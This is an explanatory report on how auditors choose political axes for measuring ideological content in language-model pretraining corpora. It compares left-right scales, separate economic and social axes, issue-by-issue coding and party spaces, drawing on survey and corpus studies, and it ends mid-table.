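# Choosing the ideological axes for auditing a pretraining corpus

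## What is a political audit of a training corpus, and why does it need axes?

A pretraining corpus is the body of text, mostly web pages, from which a language model first learns to predict the next word. A political audit measures the political positions its documents express. The auditor usually draws a random sample, has a classifier label each document, and reports whether the positions balance. Researchers are interested in these audits because earlier studies often found that language models give left-leaning or libertarian answers, and most researchers assume that the training text has something to do with it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, audited the text behind the open models OLMo, Falcon and Pythia and found more left-labelled than right-labelled documents in every dataset. To report a result like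 that, an auditor must first choose the axes, which means deciding what "left" and "right" mean for a web page.

### A body of text nobody can read

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the latest OLMo models, describes its training corpus in unusual detail. The corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, holds 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 3.87 billion documents. Web pages supply 76% of the tokens, and academic PDFs and computer code supply most of the rest. A person who spent one second on each document, without sleeping, would need more than 120 years. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, and using the usual rule of thumb of three words to four tokens, reading all of Dolma 3 Mix would take about 35,000 years, day and night.

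The developers can't read the whole corpus either. They started with 252.6 billion crawled documents and used software to reduce them. Filters for spam, adult content, odd lengths and languages other than English removed about 85%, and removing duplicates took out three quarters of what remained. A classifier then sorted the pages into 24 topics, including politics, and the developers reweighted the topics to improve the model's test scores, which sharply increased the share of science and software. None of these steps selects documents by political position, but any of them could shift the mix of positions, and nobody would know without measuring it.

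### Sample, filter, label, aggregate, compare

Even automated audits use samples. Ceron and colleagues needed about a day to classify 100,000 documents on one large graphics card. At that rate, the same card would take a century to classify all of Dolma 3 Mix. So they drew 500,000 documents by reservoir sampling, which goes through a corpus once and gives every document the same chance of selection. They excluded the code and mathematics subsets, then removed non-English text, leaving 473,837 documents.

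Most web pages have nothing to do with politics, so the next step is to filter them out. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, point out that a left–right classifier has no defined behaviour on non-political text and will return a label even for a recipe. They had assumed that one of their datasets, news articles from the public web archive Common Crawl, was entirely political because it came with political labels. Their best filter accepted only a third of the articles, and when they looked through the rejects, most were indeed not about politics. The filter selects by topic, which they concede is second best, because an encyclopedia article can be about politics without taking a side. Ceron and colleagues have no separate filter. Their classifier labels each document left, right or neutral, and "neutral" covers both recipes and centrist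 editorials. Documents labelled left or right count as *politically engaged*. Only about one in twenty documents in their pretraining corpora did, which is one reason the samples have to be so large.

A classifier can label a document as a whole or issue by issue. For each issue, it records a *stance*, which is whether the document expresses support for, opposition to, or neutrality on one stated policy. Ceron and colleagues used both methods, with eight issues for the stances.

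The auditor then adds up. For whole documents the usual summary is the *left/right ratio*, the number of left-labelled documents divided by the number of right-labelled ones, where 1 means balance. For a single issue, Ceron and colleagues use

(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. Three supporters for every opponent gives 0.5, and an even split gives 0. Neutral documents drop out of both measures, so neither tells a reader how much political text there was to begin with.

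Finally, the auditor compares the corpus with another corpus, or with the answers of a model trained on it, because a ratio of 1.5 means little on its own.

### Stances, weights and scores

A little notation makes the role of the axes plain. Number the issues from 1 to n. A document is a list of stances,

x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

in which each entry is +1 if the document supports the policy, −1 if it opposes it, and 0 if it is neutral or silent. An *axis* is a list of weights of the same length,

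w = (w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

and the document's score on that axis is the weighted sum

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

By the convention used from here on, negative scores are left and positive scores are right.

The stances alone have no political direction. A document favouring tax cuts and one favouring tax rises can each earn a +1 if the auditor has listed both policies. The sign of each policy's weight sets the direction. Choosing that sign is called *pole assignment*, and it determines which end of the axis support for the policy counts towards, with opposition counting towards the other. The size of the weight determines how much the issue counts, and a weight of zero removes it.

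Some pole assignments are less obvious than others. Ceron and colleagues count support for an expanded welfare state as left and support for law and order as right, which few readers would dispute. But they also count "open foreign policy", which they define to include trade, as left, and "liberal economic policy", meaning free markets and deregulation, as right. An article praising a free-trade agreement could count as support for both, and would then score one point for each side.

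A classifier that labels a whole document left or right in one step still uses an axis, but nobody has written down the weights behind it. They are implicit in the wording of the prompt and in whatever the classifier learned in training.

A total across several issues also depends on *salience*, the share of a corpus's political text that is about each issue. Suppose two invented corpora each have 1,000 politically engaged documents, all about either welfare or crime. In both, the welfare documents split three to one for the left and the crime documents three to one for the right. If the first corpus has 800 documents on welfare and 200 on crime, it contains 650 left documents and 350 right ones, a left-to-right ratio of 1.86. If the second has 200 on welfare and 800 on crime, its ratio is 0.54, even though opinion on each issue is split the same way in both corpora.

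### Three decisions that look like one

"This corpus leans left" sounds like a single finding. It rests on three decisions, and people often run them together.

The auditor has to choose both an axis, which sets which issues count and with what weights and signs, and a zero point that divides left from right. The zero point can be any score c, with documents above c counted as right and documents below it as left. An article defending universal public health insurance is left of centre if the zero point lies midway between Democrats and Republicans, but close to the centre in much of Europe. Moving the zero point can change the totals a lot. Suppose 100 politically engaged documents divide into 60 on the left and 40 on the right, a left-to-right ratio of 1.5. If c shifts so that the 15 mildest documents on the left cross over, the split becomes 45 to 55, a ratio of 0.82, even though the axis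 and the text are the same.

The remaining decision is what counts as balance. One standard is equal numbers, and another is agreement with public opinion. If 60% of a country's voters hold left-wing positions, a left-to-right ratio of 1.5 matches public opinion. An auditor can also decline to set a standard. Ceron and colleagues report ratios, but they write that their paper "does not argue for equal balance across the spectrum", because giving every opinion equal room would mean including defenses of Nazism. They ask only that developers document what is in the data.

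This report is about the first of these decisions, the choice of axis. It comes before the choice of zero point because a zero point has to lie on an axis. It also raises the problem of whether anyone can defend a choice of axis without assuming in advance which corpora are balanced.

### One newspaper column, coded four ways

Auditors have four main options, and one invented document can show how they differ. In this example, a Polish newspaper prints a column that calls for larger child benefits and opposes same-sex marriage, and an English translation appears on the web (Dolma 3's filters would discard the Polish version). With child benefits as issue 1 and same-sex marriage as issue 2, the column's position is x = (+1, −1).

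| Option | Weight on child benefits | Weight on same-sex marriage | Result for the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| US left–right scale | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Economic axis | −1 | 0 | −1 (left) |
| Social axis | 0 | −1 | +1 (right) |
| Issue by issue | none | none | supports one, opposes the other |
| Party space | economic axis, as above | social axis, as above | the nearest party |

A *left–right scale* is a single axis that combines economic and social positions, and in most audits its two ends are the views of Democrats and Republicans. Support for either policy counts as left on this scale, so the column's support for one and opposition to the other cancel. It scores 0, the same as a recipe, even though it is not neutral. The score would move right if the audit doubled the weight on marriage, and left if it doubled the weight on benefits. The column's content gives no basis for choosing between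 those weights.

Using a language model to label documents doesn't remove the difficulty. The prompt that Ceron and colleagues used lists "social programs" among left-leaning positions and "traditional values" among right-leaning ones, and reserves the neutral label for balanced coverage, so none of the three labels fits the column. Volf and Simko acknowledge that a text can support both sides and might belong in a "mixed" class, but their data are labelled only left, centre or right, with the left tied mostly to the Democratic Party and the right to the Republicans. Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on web documents they had labelled by hand, but kept only those whose stances all leaned the same way. They would have excluded the column, so the test did not measure the classifier's accuracy on documents like it.

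The political terms "left" and "right" come from where deputies sat in France's Estates-General. In May 1789 the Third Estate, the commoners, had to choose between two ways of checking deputies' credentials. A roll call of more than 500 people was too slow, so the reformers gathered to the president's left and the traditionalists to his right, as Bienfait and van Beek (2014) recount in *Political Left and Right*. By 11 September, when the assembly voted on a royal veto, the two camps had settled into those seats. The right wanted to keep the veto, some aristocratic privileges and an unelected upper house, according to The Conversation's *How the politics of the left lost its way*, so the dispute was about who should rule. A refurbishment that began in December 1791 moved the president's chair to the opposite side of the hall, which put the old left on his right, but each group kept its name.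 The terms took on more economic meaning with socialism and class politics in the following century. According to historians in TIME's *What to Know About the Origins of ‘Left’ and ‘Right’ in Politics*, they became primary political identities only by the first decade of the 20th century, and Americans adopted them later still. US parties had often followed region and economic interest, and the same historians say they hardened around shared ideologies in about the 1960s. The modern American combination of economic and social positions is therefore fairly recent, and Bienfait and van Beek conclude that "there is no single content-based definition of left and right".

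Outside the United States, social liberalism and left-wing economic views do not reliably go together. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) compares people's social liberalism with their economic position and finds a median within-country correlation of −0.015 across the 83 countries where the comparison was possible. In Austria, socially conservative voters are to the economic left, like the Polish column. These figures describe people's attitudes, and text might show a different pattern. The nearest evidence on text is *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which scored political conversations with chatbots on separate economic and social axes and found positive but modest correlations, between 0.21 and 0.36 in three collections. However, *A conceptual framework for ideology in online discourse* (2026), which mostly argues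 for looking beyond left and right, grants that the single scale is hard to improve on as a general measure of ideology in the United States.

The second option scores economic and social positions on separate axes. The *economic axis* covers taxes, spending, welfare, regulation and ownership. The *social axis*, which some authors call cultural, covers civil rights, sexual morality, religion, crime and immigration. The column scores left on one axis and right on the other, and the two scores don't cancel out. The auditor reports two ratios, which can conflict, and still has to assign positions to poles within each axis.

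Issue-by-issue coding uses no weights or poles. It records that the column supports larger child benefits and opposes same-sex marriage, without combining the two positions. This loses the least information about the document. But an audit of fifty issues produces fifty numbers, and a reader who asks whether the corpus is balanced gets no single answer.

A *party space*, the last option, is a set of axes on which researchers have placed political parties, either by asking experts or by coding the parties' manifestos. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) uses two scores for each party from the ParlGov database to place the party's politicians on a ten-by-ten grid. An auditor could place a document on such a grid and find the nearest party. For the column, that is likely to be Law and Justice, the Polish party that introduced a monthly child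 benefit when in government and opposes same-sex marriage. But the result depends heavily on which parties are in the space. Suppose it contains only an idealised Democratic Party at (−1, −1) and an idealised Republican Party at (+1, +1), with the economic score first. The column, at (−1, +1), is then exactly two units from each, so the auditor has the same problem as with the single scale.

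## What changes when economic and social positions are scored separately?

Economic and social scores can conflict in real text as well as in an invented newspaper column. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* includes 19,427 chatbot conversations in which the user takes a political stance. A language model scored those stances on both axes from −2 (left) to +2 (right). The average was −0.25 on the economic axis and +0.21 on the social axis, so the users leaned mildly left on the economy and mildly right on social questions. Averaging the two scores with equal weights gives −0.02, which most readers would take for balance.

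Merging the axes also distorts comparisons between collections. Users in WildChat, a collection from public ChatGPT services, averaged −0.23 on the economy and +0.10 on social questions. Users in LMSYS-Chat, which comes from a site for comparing models, averaged −0.26 and +0.39. Averaging the two scores puts WildChat slightly left, at about −0.07, and LMSYS-Chat slightly right, at about +0.07, even though LMSYS-Chat users were a little further left on the economy. These leanings are small and come from chatbot messages rather than web pages, but the same arithmetic applies to a pretraining corpus.

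### What goes on each axis

Researchers mostly agree about the core of each axis. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* defines the axes for its classifier in the usual way, with taxes and welfare on the economic axis and religion and minority rights on the social axis.

Several large issues, including crime, have no agreed place on these axes. Many schemes put crime on the social axis, but the same classifier also scored a third axis, which runs from civil liberties and distrust of state power to order, surveillance and strong leadership. A call for tougher policing fits that axis at least as well. The Political Compass, an online questionnaire that researchers often give to language models, has no third axis, and its social axis runs from libertarian to authoritarian. A devout person who distrusts the police would score to the right on the classifier's social axis and towards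 liberty on its third. On the Compass, the two attitudes would move the person's score in opposite directions along the same axis.

Trade is harder to score, because researchers disagree about the direction as well as the axis. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, describe Donald Trump's 2016 opposition to trade agreements as left of the Republican norm on economics, but Ceron and colleagues count openness to trade as left. An article attacking a trade agreement is therefore left-wing on the first reading and right-wing on the second.

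Malka and colleagues treat immigration as a cultural issue, but an article claiming that immigrants push down wages makes an economic argument. The environment appears in neither of the classifier's definitions. A carbon tax is a form of state intervention, so it could go on the economic axis, but an article about a duty to protect nature might not mention the economy.

The choice of axis for a topic can reverse a result. Suppose a corpus has 100 documents on taxes and welfare, 60 left and 40 right, and 100 on immigration, 30 left and 70 right. If immigration goes on the social axis, the left/right ratio on the economic axis is 1.5. If it goes on the economic axis, that ratio falls to 90/110, or 0.82.

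### Do economic and social conservatism go together?

A second axis is only useful if it adds information. If everyone who favoured tax cuts opposed abortion, and everyone who opposed tax cuts supported it, an auditor could score either issue and infer the other. Some psychologists have expected something close to this, arguing that a need for security and certainty attracts people both to traditional morals and to the existing economic order. Political scientists have generally been more sceptical, and think people learn from parties and the media which positions go together.

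Malka and colleagues tested the assumption with World Values Survey data from 325,802 respondents, in 229 national samples from 99 nations between 1989 and 2014. They used three measures of social attitudes: views on abortion and homosexuality combined, views on immigration, and views on women's role in the workforce. One economic measure combined views on income inequality with views on the government's responsibility to provide for people, and the other covered views on private or government ownership of business. They scored every answer so that higher meant more right-wing, then calculated the correlation within each nation for each of the six pairs of one social and one economic measure. A positive correlation means that people who are right-wing on one measure tend to be right-wing on the other.

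| Social attitude | Economic attitude | Mean correlation | Nations significantly positive | Nations significantly negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion and homosexuality | Welfare and inequality | −0.027 | 15.3% | 37.8% |
| Abortion and homosexuality | Business ownership | −0.023 | 20.8% | 35.4% |
| Immigration | Welfare and inequality | −0.046 | 11.1% | 46.9% |
| Immigration | Business ownership | −0.058 | 7.4% | 58.0% |
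| Women's role | Welfare and inequality | −0.013 | 12.2% | 36.7% |
| Women's role | Business ownership | −0.023 | 8.2% | 34.0% |

For every pair, negative correlations were more common than positive ones. Where the two kinds of attitude are related, people who are right-wing on social questions are more often left-wing on the economy.

The correlations are tiny, however. The average survey had about 1,400 respondents, and at that size a correlation of roughly 0.05 is statistically significant. Survey error probably explains some of the weakness, since several attitudes were measured with a single question. Random error pulls correlations towards zero, but it doesn't turn positive correlations into negative ones. When Malka and colleagues controlled for age, sex, education and income, four of the six relationships stayed negative and the other two were close to zero. When they swapped the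 predictor and the outcome, only three were clearly negative. The results are therefore strong evidence against a general left–right bundle, but weaker evidence for a general bundle in the opposite direction.

Much of the negative pattern comes from countries that were under communist rule during the Cold War. Between 52% and 84% of those countries had a significant negative correlation, depending on the pair, and almost none had a positive one. Correlations elsewhere were more mixed. When views on abortion and homosexuality were paired with views on business ownership, positive correlations were slightly more common (27.5% of nations) than negative ones (23.2%). But even outside the post-communist countries, opposition to immigration went with support for government ownership in 46.4% of nations, and with support for private ownership in only 10.7%.

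Economic and social positions line up in the familiar left–right way mainly among people who are interested in politics and live in countries that are highly developed or relatively liberal about sexual morality. Even among these people, the relationship was only slightly positive or flat. Malka and colleagues suggest that politicians combine positions to build coalitions, and that people who follow politics learn these combinations. They acknowledge that their data can't establish this cause, and they did not measure features of party systems that might matter.

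The finding about political interest matters because people who write about politics online are probably more interested in it than the average survey respondent. An English-language corpus probably also overrepresents text from rich countries. Both would make the left–right bundle stronger in a corpus than in the world's population, so an auditor can't simply apply the survey results to text.

### The protection–freedom axis

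Malka and colleagues call the pattern they found more often the *protection–freedom axis*. It runs from economic intervention combined with social traditionalism to free markets combined with social liberalism. People at the first end want the state to protect them from economic insecurity and to protect traditional norms, while people at the second want fewer economic and social restrictions.

Their explanation is that the same background can push people in opposite directions on the two axes. In the surveys, people with a stronger need for security and certainty were further right on social questions and further left on economic ones. People with more education or income showed the reverse pattern. These findings are also associations, but they make it more plausible that the combination is a coherent outlook rather than confusion.

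The notation for axes shows how this one relates to the left–right scale. Let *e* be a document's economic score and *s* its social score. A left–right scale with equal weights adds them, and the protection–freedom axis subtracts one from the other:

left–right = e + s

protection–freedom = e − s

The Polish column (e = −1, s = +1) scores 0 on the left–right scale because its two positions cancel out, but it scores −2 on the protection–freedom axis, as far towards protection as the scores allow. The average chatbot user's conversations in the opening example (e = −0.25, s = +0.21) look balanced on the left–right scale, at −0.04, but lean towards protection on the other axis, at −0.46.

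If economic and social scores have equal variance and a correlation of r, the left–right axis accounts for (1 + r)/2 of their total variance, and the protection–freedom axis accounts for (1 − r)/2. The left–right axis therefore captures all of the variance when r = 1, but only 47% when r = −0.058, the lowest average in the table above. That is slightly less than the protection–freedom axis captures, so an auditor who could keep only one axis for such data would have no statistical reason to prefer left–right.

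An auditor who keeps both the economic and social scores needs to report them jointly. Suppose one corpus contains only the two standard combinations, with 50 documents that are left on both axes and 50 that are right on both. A second corpus contains only the other two combinations, with 50 documents that are left on the economy and right on social questions, and 50 that are the reverse. Both corpora have a left/right ratio of 1 on each axis, so reporting the ratios separately would hide this difference. A table with one cell for each of the four combinations would show it.

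### The evidence from text

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* found modest correlations between economic and social scores of 0.21 in WildChat, 0.27 in ShareChat (a collection of conversations that users chose to make public), and 0.36 in LMSYS-Chat. By the formula above, and assuming equal variation, a left–right axis would capture between 60% and 68% of the variation. That is more than it would capture in the survey data, but it would still lose about a third or more of the variation.

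These correlations are compatible with the averages because they describe only how individual users differ from the average. Users who were further left than average on the economy also tended to be further left than average on social questions, but the average user could still be on the economic left and the social right.

However, if a user took a stance on only one axis, the classifier's instructions were to score the other axis 0, which can hide a strong relationship between the two. For example, 100 users might be split evenly between people who are left-wing on everything and people who are right-wing on everything. If half of each group talks only about taxes and the other half only about abortion, every conversation has a 0 on one axis, and the correlation is 0 even though the users' economic and social views align perfectly.

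Errors in scoring probably lower the correlations too. When a second language model scored the same messages, its economic scores had a correlation of only 0.71 with the first model's. But the same model assigned both the economic and social scores, and it may have tended to score messages with left-wing economics as socially left-wing, which would raise the correlations. The published correlations don't show which effect is larger. They are decent evidence that economic and social positions are related in text, but weaker evidence of how closely.

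An audit of a pretraining corpus would face the same difficulty, because a web page about tax policy often doesn't mention abortion. Scoring silence as 0 is harmless when an auditor adds up stances, but it can distort the correlation between the axes. To measure that correlation, the auditor should record silence as missing and use only documents that take a position on both axes. Such documents may be rare, so the audit may need a larger sample.

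### Feng and colleagues and the Political Compass

Researchers scored language models on two axes before they audited pretraining corpora this way. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether partisan text would move a model on the Political Compass. The respondent strongly disagrees, disagrees, agrees or strongly agrees with each of the Compass's 62 statements. Weighted sums of the answers give an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10.

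Feng and colleagues assembled six corpora of similar size: left, centre and right versions of both news articles and Reddit posts. They sorted the news using ratings from the media-rating site AllSides and the Reddit posts using existing lists of partisan forums, and they filtered out hate speech. They then continued training two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus and gave them the test again. RoBERTa fills in blanks, so they asked it to complete "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probability of words like "agree" with that of words like "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a free response, and a separate classifier judged whether it agreed with the statement.

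Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift the paper highlights came from training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved its social score from 2.97 to −3.03, almost a third of the scale. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, the Reddit corpora changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and its economic score by 0.90, while the news corpora changed them by 0.64 and 0.61.

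Each corpus had a single left–right label, but the effects differed by axis. Reddit text moved RoBERTa more on social questions than on economic ones, while news moved it about equally on both. Feng and colleagues suggest that people discuss social issues more on social media because economic issues require more background knowledge. They were explaining why the original models had stronger social than economic leanings, but this could also explain the Reddit result. The comparison between axes is only suggestive, because a point on one axis of the Compass may not equal a point on the other.

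Later work found serious problems with using the Compass on language models. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed earlier studies and found that most forced models to pick one of the multiple-choice options. Models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to choose. Their answers also depended on how they were forced and how the statements were worded, and changed again when they could answer at length. The criticism of forced choice applies more to RoBERTa, the source of Feng and colleagues' six-point shift, than to GPT-2, because RoBERTa had to fill in a blank, which is close to a forced choice, while GPT-2 could respond in free text.

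Researchers still use the Political Compass. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that a fixed-choice format misses much of what a model might say, but defends the Compass as a consistent basis for large comparisons. It also cites earlier evidence that models lean in the same direction on many political tests. Feng and colleagues report similar findings from another questionnaire. Agreement between tests is better evidence of the direction of a difference between two models than of where the centre lies, because several tests could share the same error.

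Two of the Compass's statements show how that could happen. One is that a company's only social responsibility is to deliver profits to its shareholders, and the other is that mothers may have careers but their first duty is to be homemakers. A moderate conservative could reject both and, on the obvious scoring, would move left on the economic axis and towards the liberal end of the social axis. If many statements put one side's view in a strong form, people on that side will disagree with them and be scored closer to the other side than they should be. The position of zero therefore depends on how the test's designers worded the statements. An auditor who writes a list of stances for classifying documents can make the same mistake and, with two axes, has to avoid it on each.

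### Why stop at two?

Scoring economic and social positions separately stops them from cancelling each other out, but positions on different issues can still cancel within an axis. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Ideology Takes Multiple Looks*, divided ideology more finely, into five domains and twelve facets. They collected English tweets on 14 controversial topics, including abortion, the war in Ukraine and Black Lives Matter. For each facet, three annotators decided whether a tweet was relevant and, if so, whether it was left, centre or right. Political scientists and linguists have used a related method to annotate news articles paragraph by paragraph.

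The table gives the number of left and right labels for each facet in the final 12,594 tweets. The agreement scores are Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Domain | Facet | Left | Right | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Political regime | 39 | 59 | 0.93 |
| Politics | State structure | 67 | 136 | 0.88 |
| Economy | Economic orientation | 294 | 168 | 0.86 |
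| Economy | Economic equality | 520 | 33 | 0.78 |
| Culture | Ethical pursuit | 1,976 | 494 | 0.80 |
| Culture | Church–state relations | 33 | 18 | 0.89 |
| Culture | Cultural value | 95 | 48 | 0.93 |
| Diplomacy | Diplomatic strategy | 711 | 440 | 0.90 |
| Diplomacy | Military force | 132 | 1,130 | 0.72 |
| Society | Social development | 1,236 | 214 | 0.84 |
| Society | Justice orientation | 3,058 | 113 | 0.69 |
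| Society | Personal right | 171 | 3,104 | 0.76 |

Agreement averages 0.83, which is high for political labels. But Liu and colleagues discarded about a quarter of the labelled tweets because the annotators couldn't settle on a label. An auditor can't discard the ambiguous parts of a corpus so easily. The two most common facets, justice orientation and personal right, also had some of the lowest agreement.

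Those two facets belong to the same domain but lean in opposite directions, by 27 to 1 and 1 to 18. This is because Liu and colleagues count support for individual rights as right-wing, which many readers would find strange. As a result, 89.0% of the Black Lives Matter tweets relevant to justice were labelled left, while 87.6% of those relevant to personal rights were labelled right. The researchers also gave a right-wing label on personal rights to a tweet criticising the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion in the United States, though the tweet's other two labels were left.

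This decision has a large effect on any total. Across all twelve facets there are 8,332 left labels and 5,957 right ones, a ratio of 1.4. Reversing the poles of just one facet, personal right, changes the counts to 11,265 and 3,024, a ratio of 3.7. Neither ratio describes Twitter as a whole, since Liu and colleagues selected tweets by topic and popularity. The two ratios would differ this much even if the annotators had agreed on every tweet.

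Finer categories are also harder to label automatically. Liu and colleagues trained several classifiers, and none reached 60% on any facet by F1, a measure that penalises a classifier for doing badly on rarer labels. Some facets had very few examples to learn from. Only 68 tweets were relevant to church and state, for instance. The classifiers were small by current standards, and a newer language model might well do better, but an audit would still need enough documents on rare issues to estimate a ratio.

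The survey data also give no reason to stop at two axes. The two questions that Malka and colleagues combined into their welfare measure, on inequality and on the government's responsibility to provide for people, had an average correlation of only 0.22. The correlation between abortion and homosexuality was higher, at 0.41. In the chatbot conversations, the correlations between the economic and social axes were 0.21 to 0.36. Survey answers and scored messages are different kinds of data, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, an auditor who thinks 0.36 is too weak to justify merging economic and social positions needs a reason other than correlation to merge the two welfare questions.

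## What does issue-by-issue coding show?

Merging issues can hide a lot, so an auditor can keep them separate instead. In issue-by-issue coding, the auditor chooses a list of issues, finds the documents that discuss each one, labels their stances, and reports the score (S − O)/(S + O) for each issue. The auditor can choose the poles after seeing the counts, but still has to choose and word the issues.

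### Eight issues in the training data of OLMo 2

Ceron and colleagues took their eight issues from ProbVAA, a collection of 239 statements from voting-advice applications in seven European countries. Voters use these questionnaires to compare their own views with those of the parties. ProbVAA links each statement to one or more broad issues. Agreeing with an hourly minimum wage, for instance, counts as support for an expanded welfare state and as opposition to liberal economic policy.

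To check whether software could label such stances, Ceron and colleagues first needed human labels. They searched for documents close in meaning to the statements, sampled 200, and asked two people to label each one on all eight issues. One of them, a master's student, took 22 hours, or nearly seven minutes per document. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. It was highest on environmental protection, at 0.89, and lowest on restrictive financial policy (budget cuts, debt reduction and spending restraint), at 0.48. This suggests that people can recognise a position on environmental protection fairly reliably, but often disagree about whether a page favours fiscal restraint.

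Two language models, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-mini, then labelled the same documents, one issue at a time. Their average precision (the share of assigned labels that were correct) was 0.77 and 0.78, respectively. Both did worst on law and order, at 0.69. These figures are rough because few of the 200 documents took a position on any given issue, and only 26 did on one issue.

The table gives the results for two corpora used to pretrain OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. Dolma supplied the data for the first 90% of pretraining (measured by computation), and Dolmino, which the developers filtered more strictly for quality, supplied the data for the last 10%. A positive score means more support than opposition.

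| Issue | Support counts as | Support in Dolma | Opposition in Dolma | Dolma score | Dolmino score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | left | 1,513 | 376 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Liberal society | left | 4,219 | 1,137 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Expanded social welfare state | left | 1,427 | 438 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Open foreign policy | left | 859 | 534 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Law and order | right | 1,310 | 1,774 | −0.15 | −0.37 |
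| Restrictive migration policy | right | 413 | 588 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| Liberal economic policy | right | 681 | 2,134 | −0.52 | −0.41 |
| Restrictive financial policy | right | 363 | 1,289 | −0.56 | −0.40 |

With these poles, Dolma leans left on every issue, but by very different amounts. Documents supporting environmental protection outnumber those opposing it by 4 to 1, while documents opposing law and order outnumber those supporting it by only 1.35 to 1. A general tendency to write in favour of policies rather than against them couldn't explain the lean, because the four policies coded as right-wing all attract more opposition than support.

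Sampling error is small even for law and order, where the 95% margin is about 0.035 either way. Labelling errors are a bigger worry. If 13% of the documents labelled as opposing law and order really supported it, the split would be even. The labelling models' precision was low enough for that to be possible, if most of their mistakes ran in one direction. The lean on the environment is much more secure, because the split would be even only if 38% of the documents labelled as supporting really opposed.

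Dolmino is further left than Dolma on four issues (the environment, foreign policy, law and order, and migration) and less left-leaning on the other four. An auditor who wanted to know which corpus is further left overall would still have to choose how much weight to give each issue.

The results depend partly on the labelling method. In an earlier version of the study, Ceron and colleagues used an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, and asked it about all eight issues in a single prompt. It labelled 32% of the politically engaged documents in Dolma as supporting an expanded welfare state and 4% as opposing it, a ratio of 8 to 1, compared with 3.3 to 1 in the newer counts. On liberal society, the ratio was about 7 to 1 rather than 3.7 to 1. The newer counts are more reliable because the older labels were less accurate. Still, changing the labelling method changed the welfare result more than switching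 from Dolma to Dolmino does.

### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

Broad issues like "liberal society" leave a lot to the labeller's judgement. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) used much narrower questions. They took 32 US Supreme Court cases from a survey that asks Americans whether they agree with the Court, and looked for text about each case in five public corpora: Dolma, RedPajama, OSCAR, C4 and the Pile.

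For each case, they searched for a few topic words and the names of the parties. For *Baze v. Rees*, about execution by lethal injection, the keywords were "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees". They kept documents of under 4,000 words and asked Llama 3 70B to score each one from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly supportive), or to mark it as unrelated. In Dolma, this left 57 documents for the case with the fewest, about police entering private property without a warrant, and 2,005 for the case with the most, about people brought to the United States illegally as children. The researchers checked 80 documents by hand according to the main text, or 60 according to an appendix. The rank correlation between the human and machine scores was 0.68, compared with 0.76 between two human annotators on a first batch of 20.

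Some of these cases have no obvious place on a left–right scale. *Van Buren v. United States* concerned people who misuse a government database they are authorised to access. In the survey, 31.8% of Republicans and 31.2% of Democrats agreed with the Court. An auditor using a left–right scale would have to give this issue a weight of zero or arbitrarily label one answer left and the other right, while an issue-by-issue audit can report it without doing either.

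A scale that avoids "left" and "right" still needs defined poles. Xu and colleagues define support as agreement with the Court. But the sample prompt in their appendix, for *McDonald v. Chicago*, asks whether a document supports letting state and local governments ban handguns, and the Court had ruled that they can't. Dolma's average score for this case is 4.47, which could mean strong support for either gun rights or a ban. The sample prompt may contain a slip, or the researchers may have reversed the scores later. Either way, readers can't interpret the average without knowing the exact sentence the model scored.

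### Social and economic topics in C4

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) covers 15 politically sensitive topics in C4, a web corpus used to train models including Google's T5. The researchers had a language model adopt several personas and label the text's political orientation and stance on the topic. They found strong progressive leanings on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights, but a relatively balanced distribution on economic topics. They used equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to treat as zero. This is the right kind of test for a claim of balance, because failing to find a significant difference could mean the sample was too small.

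The economic result doesn't match the one for Dolma, where supporters of the welfare state outnumber opponents by more than three to one, and opponents of liberal economic policy outnumber supporters, also by more than three to one. The text of the two corpora might differ, but both draw heavily on the same public web archive, so the gap might instead come from the studies' different topics, wordings and labellers. Finding out would require running both methods on the same documents. The studies agree much better on social questions, where both find a strong lean to the left.

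### Do the corpus scores predict the model's answers?

One reason to measure a corpus issue by issue is to compare it with a model trained on it. Ceron and colleagues put the ProbVAA statements to the OLMo models. To avoid relying on one phrasing, they asked about each statement in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 per statement. They scored each statement as agreements minus disagreements, divided by the total, and combined the scores by issue, giving more weight to statements that a model answered consistently. The models' stances correlated with those of their training data at 0.88 on average.

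That is a high correlation, but it is based on eight points, one per issue. If those points were independent, a single correlation of 0.88 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.98. They aren't fully independent, because one statement can count towards several issues, as the one on the minimum wage does.

The correlation also depends on which side of each issue the auditor calls "support". Suppose a corpus and a model have these scores on four policies, all worded so that support is left-wing:

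| Policy | Corpus | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Expand welfare | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Protect the environment | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Reduce police powers | 0.4 | 0.9 |
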